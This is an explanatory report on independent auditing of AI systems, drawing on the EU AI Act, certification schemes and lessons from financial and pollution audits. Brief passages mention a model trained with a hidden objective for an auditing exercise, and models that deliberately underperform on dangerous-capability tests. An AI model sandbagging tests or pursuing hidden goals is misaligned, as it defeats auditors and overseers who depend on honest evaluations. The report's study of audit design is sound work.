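The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to complete a *conformity assessment* before putting the system on the market. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Most providers of stand-alone systems won't need a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated for this work.

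| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd | A notified body, or the provider itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone systems in other listed areas, such as hiring, credit and education | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

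So the seller of the hiring tool could examine its own documents, declare that the tool conforms and attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. A face recognition provider that uses a notified body faces a much more thorough check. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can see the training and test data. If the provider's tests are unconvincing, the notified body can run its own and, as a last resort, ask for access to the model's parameters.

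The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for a hiring tool. *Harmonised standards* are meant to supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI, doesn't create this presumption by itself.

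For biometric systems, the standards also affect who assesses them. Until a harmonised standard exists, the provider must go to a notified body. After that, a provider that applies the standard in full can choose to assess itself, so better criteria could lead to fewer outside audits.

Delays to the standards led the EU to delay the AI Act. Most of the Act's provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. The EU extended the deadlines so that technical standards and support would be in place before enforcement begins, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, which lists the new dates. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according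 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Whoever writes the standards will greatly influence what the law means in practice. They have a lot to settle because, as Davis and colleagues find, the Act gives little guidance on where in a system an audit should take place, who should take part, or which qualities they should evaluate. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, called for more openness about the writing of the standards on 27 November 2026.

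### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Private bodies have moved faster. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification for *AI agents*, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or sending emails. Its 50 or more controls fall into six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, which certifies the management system around an agent rather than the agent's behaviour.

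AIUC-1 combines process criteria with tests. An accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical testing. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells AI customer-service agents, the whole process takes about four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the agent must undergo new technical tests at least every three months to keep it. Frequent retesting makes sense because the supplier may replace the agent's model several times a year.

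KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own AI tools had gone through more than 900 technical tests on the way to certification. Some of the tests used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Nine hundred tests can expose many faults, but even if a tool passed them all on randomly drawn inputs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300 by the 3/*n* rule.

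In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced that they would pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a report that many businesses already ask their software suppliers for. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's internal controls, using AICPA criteria that cover security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* distinguishes Type 1 reports, on whether the controls are suitably designed, from Type 2 reports, on whether they worked in operation.

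A buyer can learn from a SOC 2 examination whether the supplier restricts which employees see customer records, and from an AIUC-1 examination whether an outsider could trick the agent into revealing them. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners present the combination as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk is a narrower subject than harm to the public. AIUC-1 also has controls on safety and society, but Zeltser warns that a company can satisfy some of them with documents alone.

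Desai calls the pairing a promising step, though Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited. Zeltser is more cautious. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier chooses which agent to submit and which tools and data the audit covers. AIUC also writes the criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Its founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That gives them a real incentive where the insurance pays out, for instance after a data leak, but a much weaker one for harms that don't lead to claims.

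### Whether to set standards early

The argument for setting standards early is that audits can't be compared without them. Under the White House accord, two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity", according to Desai. A buyer who reads two favourable reports can't tell which company is safer, and a developer can choose the most lenient method. AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that legal ambiguity holds up adoption and that companies need a single clear standard. Desai and Kvist both sell audits or certificates, but the comparability problem exists regardless of their commercial interest.

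A standard written too soon could commit auditors to weak methods. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use, but decided that the market was not mature enough. Best practice is still emerging, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and firms would find it harder to update their methods. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If a standard required such a metric, even careful auditors would have to use it. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, which is a long time in the life of an AI model.

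Kvist's favourite precedent is the car industry, where insurers helped create crash-test standards: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." The comparison supports both sides, because crash tests made cars comparable and led manufacturers to improve them, but manufacturers also designed for the test. When the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced a crash in 2012 that struck only the front corner on the driver's side, only three of the first eleven luxury and near-luxury cars it tested earned a good or acceptable rating. Some manufacturers then strengthened the driver's side and neglected the passenger's, until the institute began testing that as well. The early standard did a lot of good because the institute kept changing it. Engineers also broadly agreed on what counted as a serious injury to a crash-test dummy, and AI auditors often lack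 that kind of agreement.

Frequent revision can make certificates harder to compare, however. If AIUC changes its tests every quarter, certificates issued in January and October may rest on different evidence. Even long-established criteria need updating. The AICPA is revising the criteria behind SOC 2 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

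Standards-setters could resolve much of the dispute by treating the parts of an audit separately. They could standardise now how auditors identify the version they tested, draw a sample, describe their access and report failures, because none of this requires agreement on how safe a system must be. They can standardise measurement methods as researchers validate them. The UK government notes, for example, that BSI already uses an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, to measure bias consistently. Thresholds should come last where nobody yet knows how to measure the harm, but can come sooner where measurement is easy, as with dangerous dosage advice.

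Waiting for good standards also has a drawback. The EU moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, which gave standards bodies more time to write them properly but also means that the Act's high-risk requirements don't bind sellers of hiring tools for another 16 months.

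## What makes an audit good, and what skills does it take?

Good criteria are of little use if the auditor misses a fault, or finds it and keeps quiet. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo built both failures into what is probably the best-known definition of audit quality. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote DeAngelo's wording, which amounts to a product of two probabilities:

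quality = chance of finding a serious fault × chance of reporting it, once found

DeAngelo was writing about company accounts and was referring to buyers' estimates of the probabilities, but the definition works just as well for AI. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of finding a given serious fault in an AI company's safety measures and a 50% chance of reporting it once found. Quality is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the auditor exposes three in ten serious faults on average.

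Suppose also that 20 of 100 companies have a serious fault and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The auditor reports 6 of the 20 and gives a clean opinion to the other 94 companies, 14 of which have a fault. A clean opinion therefore lowers the risk from 20% to 14/94, or about 15%. An auditor with a quality of 0.9 would report 18 companies and clear 82, of which 2 have a fault, so the risk after a clean opinion would be about 2.4%. In general, if a share *p* of companies has a serious fault and quality is *q*, the risk after a clean opinion is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*).

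An auditor would need a quality of about 0.79 to bring the risk down from 20% to 5%. Skill alone isn't enough if the auditor is reluctant to report faults. An auditor who found every fault but reported only half of them would have a quality of 0.5, and a clean opinion would still leave a risk of 11%. The chance of reporting a fault depends largely on who pays the auditor and who controls access, while the chance of finding one depends more on skill, time and what the auditor can see.

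False alarms make both bad reports and clean opinions less reliable. If the first auditor also wrongly faulted 10% of the sound companies, 8 of the 14 companies with a bad report would have done nothing wrong, and the risk that a company with a clean opinion is unsound would rise slightly, to about 16%.

### Why buyers can't see quality

If 80 of 100 companies deserve approval, an auditor who approved all 100 without doing any work would be right about 80 of them. Each buyer sees a single clean opinion, which looks the same whether it took three months or an afternoon, and most buyers would never have cause to complain.

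Buyers tend to judge an audit by the auditor's reputation. Simunic and Stein argue that a respected name leads readers of the accounts to think a material error is less likely. DeAngelo thought large firms deserved this trust because a firm caught covering up for one client could lose all the others. Simunic and Stein found this argument vague about why a large firm would be better at discovering faults. Similarly, a famous accounting firm has a lot to lose by hiding a fault in an AI model, but its fame is no evidence that its staff can find a dangerous ability in one.

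Accountants also disagree about how to measure quality after an audit is finished. Regulators mostly check whether the auditor did the work that the standards require. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, prefer to measure accuracy, meaning whether the audited accounts were free of material misstatements. By this measure, audits of listed US companies do well. Since 2007, these companies have had to withdraw and correct their accounts at a rate that is low compared with 5%, a common rule of thumb for acceptable risk.

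The obvious objection to judging auditors by accuracy is that an idle auditor who approves everything is usually right. Doxey and colleagues reply that people who raise this case are worried that the auditor will be wrong next time, which is still a worry about accuracy. (One of the paper's four authors acknowledges support from a professorship named after Ernst & Young.) Their reply is right, but a count of corrected accounts can't establish how accurate an auditor is, because it includes only the errors that somebody later discovered. The count also depends on how honest companies are to begin with. AI has no well-established equivalent of a corrected set of accounts, so a similar count for AI audits would be even less informative.

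Doxey and colleagues also asked 17 members of company audit committees, which choose and supervise auditors, to pick between two audit teams 12 times. A record of accurate opinions mattered most to them, but the auditor's communication mattered almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the accuracy record. A company choosing its first AI auditor has no such record, but it can easily tell who communicates well.

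### How outsiders can check an auditor

The most direct check is to plant known faults. An examiner could take 20 test copies of the pharmacy's chatbot, give each one a fault, such as a wrong dose for small children, and mix them with unaltered copies. If the auditor reports 12 of the 20, the estimate of quality is 0.6. With so few faults, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. The unaltered copies show how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

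Researchers at Anthropic ran a small exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Such exercises mostly measure how likely auditors are to find a fault, not how likely they are to report it, because auditors who know it is an exercise have no reason to suppress the result. The examiner can also plant only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of.

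Comparing auditors' findings can give a rough estimate of how many faults they all missed. Suppose two auditors examine the same system separately. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first auditor's 12. This suggests that the second auditor finds about half of all faults, so its 10 are probably about half of a total of 20. The auditors found 16 different faults between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the auditors work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If both auditors rely on the same benchmark, they will miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

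Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also suggest *re-performance*, in which a second auditor with equivalent access repeats the work. This requires the first auditor to keep detailed records. If the first auditor also registered the planned tests in advance, the second can see whether any results are missing. Re-performance roughly doubles the cost and exposes sensitive files to more people, so an oversight body would probably repeat only a sample of audits.

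Inspecting the auditor's files is cheaper. The inspector reads the working papers and checks whether the evidence supported the opinion, as financial regulators have done for two decades.

### What inspections of financial auditors have found

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it must publish the results. The most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits with a *Part I.A deficiency*, which means that the auditor signed the opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence for it, though the accounts may still be correct.

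Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest rates, which the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026:

| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| *These four combined (the "Big Four")* | *26%* | *20%* | *8%* |
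| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Other auditors do much worse. The PCAOB put the 2024 rate at 61% for firms it inspects every three years that belong to no global network. For auditors of brokerage firms, the 2025 rate was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the share of all audits that are deficient.

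The fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8% is too large to be chance, but audits may not have improved that much. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17%, and suggests that the PCAOB has weakened as an inspector. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB also lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff in a year.

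The reports' dates are also odd. All four firms' reports bore the same date the previous year, but this time the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. Firms can challenge a draft before publication, and CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the board may have removed some findings, though it acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The real improvement could well be somewhere between the two accounts, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

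DeAngelo's formula also applies to inspectors. If 20% of audits were still deficient, an inspector who found and reported only 40% of those would publish a deficiency rate of 8%. An inspectorate for AI auditors will therefore need a way to check its own inspectors, perhaps by planting deficient files among the ones they read.

### Do inspections improve audits?

The evidence that inspections improve audits is moderately good. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen, 2026) compared countries over 20 years, before and after each set up an oversight body. It found some evidence that audits improved, but the results depended on the research design and the measure of audit quality. Part of the effect appears to come from particular features, such as publishing inspection findings and having enforcement powers, according to *Auditing the auditors*, an Amsterdam Business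 School interview about the research.

Common measures of audit quality can mislead. Researchers often treat an auditor's warning that a client may go out of business as a sign of a good audit. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked several common measures against the PCAOB's inspection data. Several predicted which audits were deficient, but audits with these warnings had more deficiencies than those without. One possible reason is that some auditors issue the warnings to protect themselves.

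In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors of auditors in 20 countries. A large majority thought that auditors often changed their procedures in response to inspectors' feedback. The inspectors were judging the value of their own jobs, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of countries. But it fits with their explanation that auditors respond to avoid public criticism and enforcement. Some inspectors also thought that auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about raising quality.

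Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a private non-profit, so that it could pay staff more than a government does, but a government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. They suggest that several governments should appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could capture it. The upheaval at the PCAOB makes that suggestion look sensible, though getting governments to agree would be hard. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of audit quality and to publish the results.

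### The skills an AI audit team needs

Auditing the pharmacy's chatbot would take several kinds of expert. A statistician would draw the sample of answers and pharmacists would judge them. An engineer would work out whether a dangerous answer came from the model, the search tool or the filter. A security specialist would try to trick the chatbot into ignoring its instructions, and someone with legal and management experience would ask why senior managers had accepted the risk. A team without a pharmacist might confirm that the chatbot was polite, consistent and hard to trick, but would almost certainly miss a wrong dose that looked plausible.

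Davis and colleagues reviewed one audit of AI for reading medical scans in which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together going through every case where the AI had failed. Neither could have done this well alone, since the radiologist could tell how serious an error was and the data scientist could look for its cause.

Writers on AI auditing largely agree about the core skills. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees named technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing frontier AI requires at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors must also be able to evaluate a system's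 wider effects on society. The other two lists omit psychology and social science, even though Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover social effects.

Few organisations employ all these people, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire subcontractors or form a consortium with other firms. The lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole opinion. Otherwise, each specialist can assume that someone else has covered a risk. For example, a security firm might check whether thieves could steal customer records, and a model tester might check the chatbot's answers, while nobody checks whether an outsider could corrupt the data the model learns from.

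Published work on auditing is still far from the standard in aviation, where outside auditors follow fixed rules and must complete set training. Davis and colleagues selected 58 documents on auditing integrated systems from 4,259 and compared them with aviation practice. Most of the AI audits had no independent external auditor. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and over half did not specify who the auditor was meant to be. Most documents that used the word "auditor" did not mention the person's qualifications. Together, the documents listed 33 different qualities to assess, with an average of seven per document.

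The review shows that the research is immature, but it probably understates what commercial auditors now do, because its searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases. The immature research is still a problem for training, because a university that wanted to teach AI auditing from the published literature would find more than 28 approaches and little evidence of which ones work.

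### Building a profession

In September 2025 the UK government reported that assurance firms were struggling to hire people with the full range of skills, and that small firms found it especially hard to attract and keep them. About 12,500 people worked in the sector, but it had no clear route into AI auditing. Firms trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or taught little of practical use. Buyers could not easily judge the quality of the certificates that existed, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

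The government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying the procedures they use, or accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start with individuals. Procedures were changing too quickly to certify. Accrediting a firm requires a standard to assess it against, and few existed. A general standard would have been hard to write because assurance firms sold such varied services. UKAS was piloting accreditation, but only for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

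The government also thought it too early to create a regulated profession, as in law or dentistry. It planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies that would, in its first year, develop a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that assurance work requires, and a map of the information that assessors need from companies. A register or certificate would come later, probably for auditors first, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which defined specialisms and standards of competence for a field that had lacked them.

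Starting with individuals is reasonable, since an experienced auditor can switch to a better method more quickly than a certifier can approve it. But certification is "not a silver bullet", as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in July 2025 after interviewing 15 professionals and experts. The interviewees generally wanted certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make audits more consistent or more effective. Fifteen people is a small sample, but financial auditing supports their doubts. Qualified accountants lead the audits that the PCAOB inspects, yet in 2024 the deficiency rate was 20% at the Big Four and 61% at small firms outside the global networks. Much of that difference presumably comes from supervision, resources and the choice of clients, which no personal qualification covers.

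A single certificate would also have to cover very different jobs, since auditing lending software takes different knowledge from auditing a social network. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommends modular tracks, so auditors can qualify in their own specialism and add others later.

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for frontier AI. Auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then earn endorsements in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). Firms could earn accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality management systems, which would address part of the problem shown by the PCAOB's figures. People without the qualification could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, under someone who has it. The proposal also includes extra training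 for academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and would benefit from the income.

Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that would presumably seek this accreditation, and established firms often benefit from rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. An exam also tests what people know, which doesn't fully show whether they can find faults. Accreditors could reduce both problems by making candidates audit systems with planted faults. A newcomer who found 17 out of 20 would then have a better claim to the credential than a famous firm that found 9.

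### Whether auditors can keep pace

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks. If a developer released a new model every eight weeks, an audit of that length would always describe a model the developer had already replaced.

Automatic monitoring can speed up some of the work by running existing tests on every new version, so that the auditor can concentrate on results that have changed. Keeping up with new kinds of fault is much harder. When models gain an ability, such as working for days without supervision, they can fail in ways that last year's tests don't cover. If this lowered the first auditor's chance of finding a serious fault from 0.6 to 0.4, quality would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and the risk after a clean opinion would rise from about 15% to 17%, even though the auditor was just as skilled as before. The number of faulty companies might also rise.

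Old tests also become less reliable. A model may have seen the questions during training, or it may deliberately underperform when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train on an auditor's tests without consent. They also suggest that auditors put distinctive data in the tests and later check whether a model has learned it.

Inventing new tests takes money and early knowledge of upcoming models, and outside auditors tend to be short of both. The UK government found that auditors often have little insight into how developers build their systems, and that investors have weak market incentives to fund new methods. It set up an £11 million fund to help, with applications due to open in spring 2026. The fund may produce useful tests, but only developers can give auditors an early look at unreleased models.

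Standards for auditors also have to keep up with AI. Brundage and colleagues note that standards bodies usually take years to revise a document, while AI can change within months. They propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change, much as the PCAOB sets general principles for financial auditors. This approach requires skilled auditors, because a general principle gives little guidance to someone who doesn't already know how to test a model.

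It is also unclear when an audit opinion is out of date. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but AI auditors haven't agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit. If the pharmacy's supplier updated the chatbot's model every week without saying so, the pharmacy might not know that the audit opinion had lapsed.

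## Who pays the auditor, and how does payment shape the findings?

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, and it can choose another next year, so an auditor who reports a serious fault could lose the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no third-party audit market in which the audited party doesn't hire the auditor directly. AI developers have extra influence because they control access to their models and staff, which even an assessor who takes no money from them could lose.

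### How a client can influence an honest auditor

A company can get a favourable opinion without bribing anyone, by choosing among honest assessors. Suppose a developer's safety claim is false, and each of three assessors, judging independently, has a 70% chance of saying so. If the developer hires one at random, it has a 30% chance of a favourable opinion. If it can learn all three assessors' views before hiring the most sympathetic, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Accountants call this *opinion shopping*, and over the years it also sends more work to assessors with a reputation for leniency.

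A narrow scope can have the same effect. A seller who suspects that the hiring tool treats older applicants badly can commission an audit that only compares how it treats men and women.

The hope of repeat work is harder to observe, but credit ratings provide some evidence. Most rating agencies earn their fees from the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing one such agency with one that investors pay. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Consulting work adds to the pressure, since an auditor who upsets a client may lose both the audit and the consulting fees. There may also be a psychological effect. Max Bazerman and colleagues argued in 1997 that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial, however hard they try.

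Access to models can influence an auditor's findings, as a fee can. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to future models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), published by Mozilla, describes developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that is less commercially threatening. Developers may also suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models.

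Some assessors depend on access much more than others. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" for Redwood but no threat to its existence. Such a loss would threaten the existence of an assessor whose main work takes place inside a developer's offices.

Shlegeris describes a dilemma for assessors when a developer withholds access. If assessors make their best guess, a developer with something to hide does better by hiding it. If they assume the worst, their scores are no longer accurate and developers can dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers, rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some Google DeepMind staff then called the ratings less credible.

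### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A court-ordered scheme that began in 1996 required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state regulator.

The scheme's rules already included many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants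 paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
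- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. These *back-checks* came without warning, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

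Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting them. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

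The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Bazerman's pessimism therefore looks overdone, at least where the auditor no longer needs to please the client.

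Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions on readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those on readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

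The result for emissions is less secure than the result for honesty. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked, and would it work for AI?

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but there are some clues. Auditors' reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, though the researchers had no randomly chosen group without it. Under the old system, firms also began to report more accurately after a recent back-check.

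Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Even with checks, a reputation for leniency still brings in work if plants choose their own auditors. The argument is sensible, but confirming it would require testing the parts separately.

The package would suit an audit of the pharmacy's chatbot fairly well, because another assessor could check the error rate on a fresh sample of answers. It would suit METR's assessment of Anthropic's research much less well, because nobody knows how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A bonus could therefore only reward agreement with a second assessor, which would encourage both assessors to give the conventional answer.

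Gujarat also required its audits by law. A plant that failed to file one risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, although about three in ten plants filed nothing in a given year. A frontier developer that volunteers for an audit can usually end it with few legal consequences. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if a truthful report would cost them more than the cleaning, so honest audits of AI may change little if no one acts on them.

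The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Collusion would probably be more likely in frontier AI, where the assessors already know one another.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) conclude in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored the wrongdoing rather than upset a valuable client.

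Andersen's own records support this. In February 2001, partners discussed whether to drop Enron, whose accounting they considered aggressive. They decided to keep the client, and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, another Andersen partner, had objected to some of the accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen stopped him from advising on the audit. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen had found at least some of the problem but failed to report it.

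Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's reasoning about large firms, Andersen should have been willing to lose Enron as a client. But the Houston partners who ran the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. A large accounting firm that audits AI developers could have the same weakness if it lets the partner who earns the fee overrule the specialist who objects.

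A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business.

The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, systems design and several other services to listed companies they audit. It gives the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, requires a new lead partner every five years, and makes members of the audit team wait a year before taking a top finance job with the client. It also set up the PCAOB, which is funded by a levy on listed companies. But each company still pays its own auditor. Congress didn't make companies rotate audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported the idea.

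Letting independent directors choose the auditor works less well for AI audits than for financial audits. Investors are the main readers of a company's accounts, and directors are supposed to look after investors' interests. A safety audit is mostly for people outside the company. If an early release would make shareholders richer while putting the public at risk, the directors have a conflict of interest too.

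### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. It sold implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. EU law required PIP to have a notified body approve its quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the evidence of the fraud, which French health inspectors discovered in 2010 after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

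The PIP case doesn't show that the certifier's fee caused the failure, although people often cite it as an example of what happens when companies pay their certifiers. PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, seems not to have found any problems, whereas Andersen knew about problems and kept quiet. A certifier competing on price has a reason to skip expensive checks, but the rules also let it skip them.

PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One German patient argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed how little approved gel it was buying. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. It left compensation to national law. The German courts rejected that patient's claim, but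 in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients.

Liability therefore took over ten years to produce mixed results. It would have worked better if the law had stated what the certifier must check and to whom it owed a duty. The EU has since tightened the rules on what certifiers must check, and notified bodies must now visit each medical-device manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. AI auditors need surprise checks at least as much, because a developer can replace a model in minutes. For example, an auditor could test a chatbot through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify as the auditor's.

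### How AI assessors earn their money

Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessors live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. The best-known organisations have quite different rules.

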